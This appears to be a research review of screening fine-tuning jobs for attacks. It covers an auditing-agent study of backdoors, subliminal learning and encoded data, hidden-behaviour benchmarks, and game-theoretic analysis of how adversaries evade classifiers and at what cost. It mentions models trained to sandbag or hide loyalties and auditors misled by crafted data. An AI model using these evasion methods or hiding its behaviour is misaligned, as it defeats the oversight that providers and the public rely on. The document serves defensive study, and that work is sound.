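The test set had eight adversarial and five benign fine-tunes of OpenAI models. The adversarial ones covered six classes of attack: prompt-based jailbreaks, encoded harmful data, dilution, emergent misalignment, backdoors and subliminal learning. All eight had passed OpenAI's checks. The benign ones used the general instruction datasets Alpaca and HelpSteer, protein data, Kashmiri text, and the educational version of the insecure code.

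For each set of tools, the auditor examined every model 20 times, for a total of 160 audits of adversarial models and 100 of benign ones. The table gives the AUC and the detection rate, in percent, at three false positive rates.

| Tools | 0% false positives | 1% false positives | 5% false positives | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark alone | 0.6 | 19.4 | 29.4 | 0.761 |
| Questions to both models alone | 0 | 1.4 | 6.9 | 0.563 |
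| Dataset alone | 18.1 | 23.1 | 43.1 | 0.849 |
| Dataset and questions | 5.6 | 20.3 | 40.4 | 0.788 |
| Dataset, questions, standard benchmark | 1.9 | 35.6 | 58.8 | 0.849 |
| Dataset, questions, adapted benchmark | 45.3 | 47.7 | 57.6 | 0.865 |
| Dataset, questions, summaries | 41.9 | 43.7 | 51.1 | 0.833 |
| Dataset, questions, adapted benchmark, summaries | 0 | 4.2 | 59.5 | 0.811 |
| All of these and Python | 6.2 | 56.2 | 60.1 | 0.811 |

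In the main result, shown in the last row, the auditor used a cutoff of 9 and flagged 90 of the 160 adversarial audits (56.2%) and one of the 100 benign ones. It caught every attack at least some of the time. Subliminal learning was the hardest to detect, and the auditor was sometimes suspicious of it for reasons that had little to do with the real problem. In one such audit, the fine-tuned model gave slightly fewer harmful answers than the original (4.3% against 5.3%), but the auditor gave it a score of 6 because it found the format of the prompts suspicious.

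### Why more tools did not always help

Adding questions to the dataset lowered the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate from 23.1% to 20.3%. Extra tools generally raised the scores of adversarial models, but also those of some benign ones, because an auditor that can probe harder finds more weaknesses in any model.

Some of the differences in the table are probably measurement artifacts. Adding Python seems to raise detection from 4.2% to 56.2%, yet the AUC is the same for both sets of tools. Scores are whole numbers, and with 100 benign audits, a 1% false positive rate allows only one mistake. If three benign audits had received a 10, no usable cutoff could meet that limit, and the measured detection rate would fall sharply. Something like this probably happened, since 4.2% is not a whole number of audits out of 160 and must be an interpolation. A provider should not conclude that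 Python raises detection by 52 percentage points.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. They had an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigate the models with 13 different sets of tools, and counted a success if any of its ten final guesses was right. The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which had a second model write many varied openings for the target model to continue. Several other tools made the results worse.

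Sheshadri and colleagues call the problem a tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it. First, agents often ignored a useful tool, never calling plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Second, noisy tools distracted them. Agents that read summaries of earlier automated tests questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them, and many of their questions followed up false leads. Third, agents sometimes had the relevant evidence but failed to form the right hypothesis.

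These agents had no access to the training data, and they were told that every model had a hidden behavior. The benchmark therefore does not measure false positives, but its results suggest that a provider should give an auditor a few well-prepared tools and check that it uses them.

### A panel of ten auditors

Repeated audits of the same model often gave different scores, since an auditor may fixate on the examples it reads first. Egler and colleagues therefore tried a panel, a design they took from Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025). Ten auditors examine the job separately. A lead auditor reads their conclusions, can open the full records of their work, investigates further and gives the final score.

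With only the dataset and questions as tools, the panel of ten auditors detected 49.4% of adversarial jobs with no false positives. A single auditor using the same model and tools detected 5.6%, also with no false positives. The difference suggests that much of the single auditor's error was random variation. A panel can't correct an error that all ten auditors share, such as a false belief about what protein data should look like.

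An audit with these two tools took several minutes and cost about $1, while the average fine-tuning job cost $120. Ten audits would cost about $10 plus the cost of the lead auditor's work. If the lead auditor does not investigate too thoroughly, the total would be somewhat under a tenth of the price of the job. Benchmarks and summaries add to the cost, and Egler and colleagues do not give a price for the full set of tools.

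### Defensible false positives

Some of the high scores for benign models were reasonable. The model trained on Kashmiri text occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were not very coherent or useful. The educational insecure code could serve as a collection of working exploits. The auditor also used a disguised request to get the Alpaca model to list ways of destroying property. The original model had recognised the same request and refused it.

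In these cases the customer was honest, but the training had weakened the model. Blocking such a model, like blocking one that fails a safety evaluation, is not really a mistake, but the study counts these alerts as false positives because its labels are based on the customer's intent.

Other high scores are harder to defend. The auditor often mistook the protein model's training data for false medical information and so gave the model a high score.

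Egler and colleagues also point out that a strong auditor can jailbreak a benign model. A better auditor may therefore produce more false positives unless it counts only behavior that the fine-tuned model shows and the original does not. Even then, it has to allow for chance differences. If each model answers any given harmful prompt 5% of the time, the fine-tuned model will answer about five out of 100 such prompts that the original refuses, even though its safety has not changed.

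### How certain is the 1%?

One false positive in 100 independent audits gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.03% to 5.4% for the false positive rate. The same calculation gives roughly 48% to 64% for the detection rate.

Both intervals are too narrow because the audits were not independent. The 100 benign audits covered only five models, and auditing the protein model 20 times doesn't show how the auditor would treat contracts or poems. The sample size for learning which kinds of honest data cause false alarms is therefore five. Even if none of the five had ever caused a false alarm, up to 45% of honest datasets could still be of a kind that does, at 95% confidence. Egler and colleagues also chose the cutoff using the same audits they report results on, which makes the figures look a little better than they would on new jobs.

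However, the researchers deliberately chose some difficult benign data, so a provider whose customers mostly want a fixed output format might see fewer false positives than this test suggests.

The detection rate has similar problems. It averages over eight published attacks, weighted equally, but adversaries can choose the ones that auditors rarely catch. The auditor may also have recognised some attacks from its own training. Egler and colleagues suspect this for backdoors, which got some of the highest scores and which researchers have discussed widely as "sleeper agents".

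### The base rate

Suppose that a provider receives 100,000 jobs, 100 of them adversarial, and that the measured rates are correct. The auditor flags about 56 of the adversarial jobs and about 1,000 of the 99,900 honest ones. If $\pi$ is the share of jobs that are adversarial, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false positive rate, the chance that a flagged job is adversarial is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f} = \frac{0.001 \times 0.5625}{0.001 \times 0.5625 + 0.999 \times 0.01} \approx 5.3\%.$$

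Only about one alert in 19 is correct, and 44 adversarial jobs pass without an alert.

The result depends heavily on the false positive rate, which is uncertain. At 0.03%, the low end of the interval, there would be about 30 false alerts, and most alerts would be correct. At 5.4%, there would be about 5,400 false alerts, and only one alert in a hundred would be correct. A provider cannot tell from the study which of these to expect.

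For half of the alerts to be correct, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.056%. To demonstrate this with 95% confidence, a provider would need to test around 5,300 different honest jobs with no false alarms. A large provider could collect that many, but it would have to be sure they were honest.

Raising the share of adversarial jobs among those audited helps just as much as lowering the false positive rate. If a first screen that uses little compute narrowed the 100,000 jobs to 5,000, including 80 of the adversarial ones, an audit at the same rates would give 45 correct alerts and 49 false ones. However, the jobs that the first screen flags are probably also the most likely to mislead the auditor, so the gain would be smaller.

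### Human review of alerts

Given these numbers, a provider can hardly close an account based on the auditor's alert alone. The obvious remedy is to have a person check each alert. If each check takes half an hour, the 1,055 alerts would take about 530 hours, or 13 weeks of full-time work. At the high end of the interval, the checks would take one reviewer more than a year.

The reviewers also have to be very accurate. If they confirm 90% of the correct alerts and wrongly confirm 5% of the false ones, the provider would act against about 50 adversaries and 50 honest customers. Review would still miss the 44 adversarial jobs that raised no alert.

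People have a mixed record at auditing models. Sheshadri and colleagues mention an earlier exercise in which three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes another in which auditors classified only one of five models correctly. Two of the five deliberately underperformed on certain tasks, and the other three were benign decoys. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, skilled auditors are also scarce and vary in ability, which was one reason for automating the work.

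Reviewing an alert should be easier than either exercise, because checking a hypothesis is usually much easier than thinking of it. The teams had to discover what was wrong, while a reviewer starts with a specific claim and the training examples and model replies that support it. The reviewer can send the auditor's prompt to both models a few times to see whether the difference is real.

Comparing the model before and after training can confirm that training made it unsafe, but can't show why the customer uploaded the data. An adversary and a customer who innocently used Alpaca may both end up with models that answer a dangerous request. The provider can refuse to serve either model without judging the customer's intent. It needs evidence of intent only if it wants to close the account, and a reviewer would then have to look at the customer's stated purpose, earlier uploads and use of previous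 models. Making these decisions separately would save a lot of review time, since most false alerts would never require a review of intent.

### Attempts to mislead the auditor

The auditor has to read text written by the person it is investigating, so an adversary can try to influence it. Egler and colleagues tried to distract the auditor and failed, but they give no numbers for these attempts, which seem to have been limited. They expect that a sophisticated adversary could defeat the auditor with data that it cannot understand or that misdirects it.

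None of the eight attacks was designed with an auditing agent in mind, so the 56.2% is a detection rate for known attacks whose designers did not expect an audit. Egler and colleagues conclude that at this rate attackers "can still frequently evade the detector", even before they adapt or try again. A provider can rely less on the auditor's judgement by running some comparisons of the original and fine-tuned models on every job, regardless of how the auditor assesses the data.

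### Stronger auditors and other successors

No one seems to have repeated the experiment with a newer auditor, although Claude Sonnet 4 is now well behind the best models. Results within the study varied with the model used as the auditor. Given the dataset and questions as tools, OpenAI's o3 detected 16.6% of adversarial jobs at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 20.3% for Sonnet 4. Qwen 2.5 72B rarely gave benign models high scores, but it failed to bring out the harmful behaviour of the adversarial ones.

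A more capable model should be better at decoding data and testing hypotheses, but it is not necessarily good at predicting what training on the data will do. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee et al., 2026) tested how well models could predict from a dataset whether fine-tuning on it would increase a particular fault, such as deception or sycophancy. Seventeen frontier models had AUCs between 0.48 and 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing. At a fixed cutoff, the recent GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 were right about half the time on a balanced test.

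Chen and colleagues did much better by splitting the problem into parts. An agent based on GPT-5 searches the dataset and writes a report on its harmful patterns. From the report, a language model scores how consistently the data pushes towards the fault in question ($\gamma$) and how strongly it pushes towards misbehaviour of any kind ($B$). The forecast is then

$$p = \sigma(\beta_0 + \beta_1 \alpha + \beta_2 \gamma + \beta_3 B + \beta_4 b),$$

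where $\alpha$ is how often the fault appeared in earlier fine-tuning runs, $b$ is how often the model showed it before training, and $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability. The weights $\beta$ come from earlier runs on weaker models and other datasets. On five stronger models and new data, this method had an AUC of 0.801.

Most of the improvement came from giving the model better information. When GPT-5.6 Sol received the same four numbers, its AUC rose to 0.785, though its probabilities were less accurate. A provider that keeps records of how past jobs turned out could build something similar. The test measured faults with multiple-choice questions and did not include adversaries trying to hide their purpose, so such a system complements an audit of the trained model but does not replace it.

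Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, have the fine-tuned model describe its own behaviour. They start with one base model $M$ and make hundreds of fine-tuned copies, each with a known behaviour, such as downplaying fire risks. They then train a single extra set of LoRA weights, $A$, that makes every copy describe its behaviour truthfully. If $\Delta_i$ is the change that gave copy $i$ its behaviour, training minimises

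$$\mathcal{L}(A) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_{M + \Delta_i + A}(y \mid x)\right],$$

where $x$ is a question about the model's behaviour and $y$ is the correct description. A further round of training discourages invented answers. The provider can attach $A$ to any customer's version of the same base model and ask what it has learned.

They tried this on nine models that had been covertly trained, using outsiders' methods, to answer harmful requests in encoded form. A second program used each model's descriptions to pick the five most likely behaviours, and one of the five was correct in 57.8% of runs. This is close to Egler and colleagues' 56.2%, but the figures are not comparable because this test had no benign fine-tunes and allowed five guesses. The adapter found the weakened refusals without any training on encoded text.

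False claims could be a serious problem for this method. In a separate test, the adapter produced claims of deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of responses from models that were deliberately underperforming and in 15.8% of responses from models that were not. Shenoy and colleagues also gave the adapter to AuditBench's agent, which then succeeded 59% of the time, about the same as the 58.0% Sheshadri and colleagues report for their best tool.

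*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) provides the best-supported false positive rate of any of these studies. A script compares a model's weights before and after fine-tuning and writes a one-page summary of the words that the change affects most. A language model reads this page with a short description of the fine-tuning's purpose, then looks for anything the description does not cover. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones, a false positive rate of 2.2% (95% interval about 0.9% to 4.5%). Each clean model had its own training data, but all of them were small models for similar coding tasks, so the rate may not apply to a provider's much more varied customers.

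The method missed all 48 backdoored models trained with LoRA. Bulut got better results from a simpler check that ran the original and fine-tuned models on six example tasks, listed the words that had become more likely, and gave the list to the same language model. The language model then flagged 46 of the 47 fully fine-tuned models and 41 of the 48 LoRA ones. Evidently, comparing outputs can reveal a backdoor even when nobody knows what triggers it. Bulut did not test an adversary who knew about either check, and assumed that the description of the fine-tuning's purpose was correct, although in a fine-tuning service the adversary would write it.

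*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) presents SALVE, another method for examining encoded data, which approximates the effect of fine-tuning with readable text. SALVE recovered harmful instructions from encoded training data on two open models. As a control, the researchers ran it on a model that had not learned the encoding, where the data should have no effect.

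No provider seems to have announced that it runs an auditing agent on customers' jobs. Schulman was at Thinking Machines Lab when the study came out, and the company's terms would allow it to run such an agent. The study used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and researchers who want to repeat it there have little time before OpenAI closes the service to new jobs.

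## What evasion costs the adversary

The auditing agent caught 56.2% of adversarial jobs, so an adversary who can make a second or third attempt will often get through. A provider therefore needs to know what each attempt requires of the adversary as well as how often the screen flags one. Each attempt uses up money, time and accounts, and disguising the training data may also make the resulting model less useful. The theory of how evasion burdens an adversary began with spam filters.

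### The spammer's and the filter's utilities

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treat filtering as a game. A message $x$ has features $x_1, \dots, x_n$, such as whether it contains a certain word, and a true class $y$, malicious or innocent. The classifier gives a verdict $C(x)$. The adversary turns each malicious message $x$ into $A(x)$ and cannot touch innocent ones. On average over all messages, the two players want to maximise

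$$U_C = \mathbb{E}\Big[u_C\big(C(A(x)), y\big) - \sum_{i} V_i\Big], \qquad U_A = \mathbb{E}\Big[u_A\big(C(A(x)), y\big) - W\big(x, A(x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $u_C$ and $u_A$ are what each player gains or loses from a verdict, $V_i$ is the cost of measuring feature $i$ (summed over the features the classifier uses), and $W$ is the total cost of the adversary's changes. The $W$ term limits the adversary, because a spammer will not alter an advertisement so much that it stops selling.

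Suppose the filter uses naive Bayes, which adds up the evidence from each feature:

$$\log\frac{P(+\mid x)}{P(-\mid x)} = \log\frac{P(+)}{P(-)} + \sum_i \log\frac{P(x_i\mid +)}{P(x_i\mid -)}.$$

The filter flags a message if its score exceeds a threshold, so a spammer must change the message enough to remove the excess. The spammer looks for the set of changes that does this at the lowest total cost, and uses it only if that cost is less than the gain from getting through. Suppose a message exceeds the threshold by 3, and the change that lowers the score most per unit of cost lowers it by 0.5 at a cost of 1. The disguise then costs at least 6, so a spammer who would gain only 5 gives up, even though a disguise exists that would beat the filter.

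A filter that knows the spammer's strategy can reply. For each message $x'$ it receives, it adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages that the spammer would have turned into $x'$:

$$P_A(x'\mid +) = \sum_{x:\,A(x)=x'} P(x\mid +).$$

A message that only just passes the old filter becomes more suspicious, because disguised spam would look like that, while one that looks mildly like spam becomes less suspicious, because a spammer would have disguised it.

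Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. The simulated spammer could add or swap up to 20 words, or add up to 200 characters when changes were measured by length. The table shows how many of the 481 spam messages each filter missed when a false positive counted ten times as much as a miss.

| Spammer's changes | Ordinary filter | Filter that expects the changes |
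|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | not tested |
| Adding words | 481 | 93 |
| Adding words, with cost by length | 477 | 94 |
| Swapping words for synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The ordinary filter went from catching four fifths of the spam to catching none. When the spammer could only add words, the new filter recovered nearly all of that loss. It flagged at most one legitimate message. But the test favored the new filter, which was given the spammer's exact costs and strategy, while the spammer didn't know the filter had changed.

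When the spammer and the filter kept adapting to each other, the game never settled. Words that had made spam look innocent became signs of spam, so the spammer stopped using them, and they soon looked innocent again. The filter's results alternated between two levels, but it beat the ordinary filter in every round.

### How many queries an adversary needs

Dalvi and colleagues assume that the spammer knows the filter's weights. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, ask what happens if the adversary can only submit items and see which ones pass. They consider linear classifiers, which flag an item when $w \cdot x > T$ for some weights $w$ and threshold $T$. If $x^a$ is the item the adversary would ideally send, then sending $x$ instead costs

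$$a(x) = \sum_i a_i\,\lvert x_i - x_i^a\rvert, \qquad a_i > 0.$$

The adversary knows the features and the costs, can submit any combination of features, and starts with one item that the classifier flags and one that it passes. Under these assumptions, Lowd and Meek prove two results:

- If the features are continuous, then for any $\varepsilon > 0$ the adversary can find an item that passes and costs at most $1+\varepsilon$ times as much as the cheapest one.
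- If the features are yes-or-no and every change costs the same, the adversary can find an item that passes and costs at most twice as much as the cheapest one.

In both cases, the number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of features and the length of the numbers describing the classifier and the starting items. The adversary can succeed without learning the whole classifier. With yes-or-no features, even deciding whether a given feature can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known.

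A polynomial number of queries can still be large. Lowd and Meek trained two spam filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages and attacked them with three word lists. The median number of queries ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the list. In the typical run, the disguise required at most 17% more changes than the minimum, and it never required more than 50% extra. In 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other, the attack could not begin because the simulated adversary found no single permitted change that altered the verdict.

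Running 9,000 fine-tuning jobs would cost about $1.1 million at the auditing study's average fee of $120 per job, while sending 9,000 emails costs almost nothing. The jobs would take 94 days if run one after another at fifteen minutes each.

A provider shouldn't rely on these figures, because Lowd and Meek designed their method to be easy to analyse, not to save queries. In *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), Biggio, Corona and colleagues found that an adversary with only 100 verdicts from a malware detector could evade it nearly as often as one who knew the detector completely. A hundred jobs at $120 each would cost $12,000.

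The theorems also fit fine-tuning imperfectly, because moderation classifiers and auditing agents are not linear, and an auditor may give the same file different scores on different days. Queries are also free if the provider screens files with a classifier it offers to the public. OpenAI's public moderation tool does not match its fine-tuning screen, which frustrates honest customers but makes the tool a less reliable guide for an adversary.

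### Committing first

The filter in Dalvi's experiment counters a disguise that the spammer designed for an older filter. But a provider usually has to deploy its screen first, and adversaries then adapt to it. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a choice and a follower responds. The provider is the leader, so it should compare screens by how well they work after adversaries have adapted.

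Li and Vorobeychik (2014), in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, train a linear classifier in this way. It minimises

$$\alpha \sum_{j\ \text{innocent}} h(-w^{\top}x_j) + (1-\alpha)\sum_{j\ \text{malicious}} h\big(w^{\top}F(x_j; w)\big) + \lambda \lVert w\rVert_1,$$

where $h$ penalises wrong or hesitant verdicts, $\alpha$ sets the importance of false positives relative to misses, and the last term discourages the use of many features. The important part is $F(x_j; w)$, which is what adversary $j$ would submit after adapting to the weights $w$. Each simulated adversary has a limited number of queries and a limit on the cost of changes. If it finds no affordable disguise, it submits the original item.

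In tests on two email collections and a set of web advertisements, this classifier made fewer errors under attack than ordinary classifiers and two earlier game-based ones. But the training method depends on how accurately it models the adversary, and a provider has much less evidence about people who misuse fine-tuning than about spammers.

Committing first is a disadvantage if the screen is predictable. Suppose a provider can check each job thoroughly for only one of two kinds of attack. If it always checks for one kind, adversaries will eventually use the other, and the check will catch nobody. If it chooses at random for each job, it will catch half of the attacks of either kind, even when adversaries know this.

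Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, show more generally that the defender should randomise. In their model, an attack $v$ brings the attacker a reward $R(v)$, minus a cost $c_d$ if the defender detects it:

$$U_A(v) = R(v) - c_d \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{detected}].$$

The attacker keeps the reward whether or not the attack is detected, and $c_d$ represents the future attacks that detection prevents. These assumptions fit a ban on an account that has already used a harmful model better than a screen that blocks the model beforehand.

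The defender does best by detecting higher-reward attacks more often, so that the attacker gains nothing by choosing them over less rewarding ones. If one attack is worth $1,000 more than another and detection costs the attacker $10,000, the more valuable attack should have a detection rate ten percentage points higher. The attacker does best by imitating normal behaviour within the range of high-reward attacks.

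In this game, the attacker's gain is the defender's loss, apart from false alarms, which the attacker can't influence. A defender who randomises well therefore loses nothing by committing first. For a fine-tuning service, this suggests auditing a random selection of jobs, with more chosen from those that use the most capable base models. The provider should make one random choice for each account and keep it, because a new draw for every upload would give a rejected adversary another chance.

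### Swapping one feature for another

In Lowd and Meek's model, every change takes the adversary further from the ideal item. Li and Vorobeychik note that some changes, such as replacing a word with a synonym, hardly matter to the adversary. They group interchangeable features and count only the substitute in each group that takes the adversary the least distance from the ideal item. On the Enron email collection, this made the distance needed for evasion much smaller, and the reduction grew with the size of the groups.

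An adaptive adversary also changes how many features a filter should use. Engineers often discard weak features so that a classifier doesn't learn chance patterns in its training data. But the adversary might substitute any discarded feature for one the filter still uses. In Li and Vorobeychik's tests, the best number of features was usually larger when the adversary could adapt.

A simpler remedy is to treat each group of interchangeable features as one feature, so that swapping one for another doesn't change the verdict. This often beat the earlier game-based methods on the Enron emails, but it did relatively poorly on the linguistics mailing list. It also requires the defender to know in advance which features are interchangeable.

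An adversary can find far more substitutes for a fine-tuning example than for a word on a list, since the same lesson can be taught in many wordings and even through different subjects. Pinneri and Louizos address this by training guard models to score all versions of a response alike. Gradient filters go further in principle, because an ideal one would give the same score to any two examples that teach the model the same thing.

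### What a fine-tuning adversary pays

Training fees are the easiest cost to count, but they may not apply to failed attempts. Microsoft doesn't charge for failed jobs, so an adversary on Azure pays a training fee only after succeeding. Preparing each dataset still takes time or money.

Getting accounts can be a much bigger obstacle. A provider may require a payment card, a verified organisation or a record of ordinary use before it allows fine-tuning. OpenAI's wind-down of fine-tuning has made a record necessary, perhaps by accident, because organisations that have never fine-tuned a model can no longer start. An adversary would therefore need an account with a history of fine-tuning. Identity checks also make bans more effective, because a banned account is hard to replace.

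A provider could, with little downside, make an account wait a few days after a failed safety evaluation before submitting another job. An honest customer with a deadline would resent the wait, but few honest customers should need many attempts.

Disguising the data can make the fine-tuned model less useful to the adversary, the one drawback of evasion that has no close equivalent for the provider's honest customers. The disguised data must still teach the model to do the forbidden task well, and most attack studies do not measure whether it does. To confirm that each attack worked, *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* used GPT-4o to judge what share of the model's answers were harmful, but a model can comply with every request and still give instructions that don't work.

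Related results suggest that the loss varies widely. Achara and Chhabra reworded online comments to hide their harmful content, but some of the comments became harmless. One of the adapted attacks on TraceGuard, the filter for paired images and text, lost none of its effect. Neither result measures how competent a fine-tuned language model remains.

A provider could measure how much an evasion reduces the model's capability by using difficult but harmless questions in the relevant field, such as university chemistry. It would ask the original model these questions, then ask the fine-tuned model the same questions in whatever form the attack requires, and compare the accuracy. An evasion that cut accuracy from 80% to 40% would be much less worrying than one that left it at 78%, even if both models complied with every harmful request.

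### The expected cost of getting through

Suppose each attempt costs $c$ and the screen detects it with probability $d$, independently of earlier attempts. The adversary first succeeds on attempt $n$ with probability $d^{\,n-1}(1-d)$, so the expected number of attempts is

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} n\,d^{\,n-1}(1-d) = \frac{1}{1-d},$$

and the expected cost of getting through is

$$\frac{c}{1-d}.$$

The table uses a cost of $120 per attempt, on the assumption that the provider charges for failed jobs.

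| Detection rate | Expected attempts | Expected cost | Chance of passing within five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56.2% | 2.3 | $274 | 94% |
| 90% | 10 | $1,200 | 41% |
| 99% | 100 | $12,000 | 5% |

The cost of evasion depends on the share of attempts that the screen misses. Raising detection from 90% to 99% cuts the misses to a tenth and multiplies the cost by ten. At 56.2% detection, evasion costs little more than two ordinary fine-tuning jobs.

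Bans add to this. If every detected attempt also costs the adversary an account worth $a$, the expected total is

$$\frac{c + a\,d}{1-d}.$$

With a made-up value of $500 per account, getting through would cost about $915 at 56.2% detection, $5,700 at 90% and $61,500 at 99%. An adversary who can obtain only five accounts may run out before succeeding, so for them the last column of the table matters more than the average cost.

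### Why attempts are not independent

The 56.2% is an average over eight attacks, and the auditor caught some of them far more often than others. Suppose, as an extreme case, that it caught half of the attacks 99% of the time and the other half 13.4% of the time. The average would still be 56.2%, and the formula would still give 2.3 attempts. But an adversary who kept using an attack from the first half would need 100 attempts on average, and one who kept using an attack from the second half would need about 1.2. An adversary who started with a random attack and switched to the other half after every failure would need about 1.8.

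Adversaries also learn from failure. Suppose each rejection helps the adversary reduce the next attempt's chance of detection by a fixed proportion. If that proportion is 10%, a detection rate of 90% falls to 81% and then to about 73%. The table gives the expected number of attempts.

| Initial detection rate | No learning | 2% reduction after each failure | 10% reduction after each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
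| 56.2% | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| 90% | 10 | 6.1 | 3.9 |
| 99% | 100 | 9.3 | 4.8 |

If adversaries learn at the faster rate, improving the screen from 90% to 99% raises the expected number of attempts by only about one. These learning rates are invented, but even slow learning removes most of the advantage of a very good screen. A provider whose screen has reached 90% may gain more by limiting what adversaries learn from a rejection than by improving the classifier.

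A provider that recognises a returning adversary and checks more closely each time becomes less likely to miss an attempt. If detection starts at 56.2% and the miss rate halves each time the provider catches an attempt, about 35% of adversaries would never get through, however often they tried. If attempts were independent and detection stayed at 56.2%, every adversary who kept trying would eventually succeed. This is the main argument for linking uploads by account, and for keeping the verdict on a file so that the same file cannot get a more favourable one later.

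### What limits the prize

An adversary will try to evade the screen only if success is worth the effort. If a hosted service refuses them, they can download an open-weight model and fine-tune it without any screening, so evading the screen gains them only what the hosted model does better than the open-weight one.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) estimates this difference in days. For each open-weight model, he finds the first day a publicly available proprietary model had reached the same score on a capabilities index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It scored 337, against 368 for the leading proprietary model, Claude Fable 5.2. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

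Raschka's method implies that every proprietary model publicly available before 1 September 2026 scored lower than Kimi K3.1 Pro. The models that OpenAI's remaining customers can fine-tune, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, are much older. An adversary who wants the most capable model that will comply therefore has little reason to attack OpenAI's service, though one without the skill or hardware to train a large open model might still find the service convenient.

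An adversary gains more from evasion when the provider offers fine-tuning on its newest model, but the advantage lasts only until open models catch up. If each attempt takes ten days, the adversary has time for about nine before then. The chance that at least one succeeds is 99% if screening detects 56.2% of attempts, 61% if it detects 90%, and 9% if it detects 99%. A late success leaves little time to benefit, but if the provider releases a better model in the meantime, the adversary can start again on that one.

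The size of the gap depends on the measure:

| Source | What it compares | Open-weight models' lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General capability, December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | General capability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Cyber attack skills, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Cyber capability, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The cyber figures come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry at the research group Epoch AI. The second compares models on an index of cyber skills. An older comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers may have tuned their models to the public tests, so an adversary could gain more by evading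 screening than the usual figures suggest.

A lag in months is also a poor measure of how much more the better model can do. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in cyber capability in April 2026, with the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat them. If a hosted model can do something dangerous that no open model can, even a few weeks of access may be valuable to an adversary.

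Open models offer little resistance to misuse. AISI reports that safeguards hardly impeded its tests, and The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese open model, refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use-biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it. An adversary may not need to fine-tune such a model, which is also cheap to run. At advertised prices, one of AISI's long simulated attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

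The open alternative also limits how much usefulness an adversary would give up to evade screening. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores about 8% below Claude Fable 5.2 on a general index. If disguising the data lowered the hosted model's score by more than that, the adversary would do better with Kimi. This comparison is crude because a general index may not track the particular skill the adversary wants, but it shows why measurements of lost capability would be useful.

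If getting through is worth $V$, a further attempt pays only when $(1-d)V > c + a\,d$. The provider can therefore deter an adversary who cares only about money with any detection rate above

$$d^{*} = \frac{V-c}{V+a}.$$

If success is worth $10,000 to an adversary and each attempt costs $120, screening must detect 98.8% of attempts to make them unprofitable, or 94.1% if each detection also costs the adversary a $500 account. A government or terrorist group might value success so highly that no realistic fee would deter it.

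### What to put in a rejection message

A message explaining a rejection helps an honest customer fix the file, but it also helps an adversary plan the next attempt. Lowd and Meek's theorems require only a yes or no, so even a rejection without an explanation gives the adversary useful information. That verdict alone carries at most one bit. Microsoft's message can name any combination of four categories, so it can carry up to four bits, and results for each of OpenAI's 13 categories could carry up to 13. In practice they carry much less, because most jobs pass and some categories tend to fail together.

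If one job in 1,000 is adversarial and the auditing agent's measured rates hold, about 18 honest customers receive a rejection for every adversary who does. Hiding the reason would frustrate all 18 to slow down one adversary. OpenAI's customers have already complained about vague messages.

The harm from a detailed rejection message depends on how often the same person receives one. An honest customer may need only one or two to find the problem, while an adversary can learn from a long series of them. A sensible compromise would be to name the category of problem after the first failure, then give less detail and require contact with a person after several. If each failure then lowered the chance of detection by 2% instead of 10%, an adversary facing a screen that starts at 99% detection would need an average of 9.3 attempts to get through, up from 4.8.

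Exact scores are riskier to reveal than categories, because an adversary can use them to tell whether a change helped even when the verdict stays the same. Naming the flagged examples would help an honest customer most, but it would also show an adversary which harmful examples the classifier had missed. The provider could name them only for customers whose identity and purpose it has checked, such as companies training a safety classifier. The provider should keep the auditing agent's full report internal, since it describes what the auditor looked for and how.

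### Testing against an opponent who adapts

The usual way to test a classifier is to measure its accuracy on held-out data. This assumes that future data will resemble past data, which an adversary has reason to prevent. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, propose simulating attacks before deploying the classifier. The tester specifies what the adversary wants, knows and can change, then works out the best attack under those conditions and measures how much accuracy falls.

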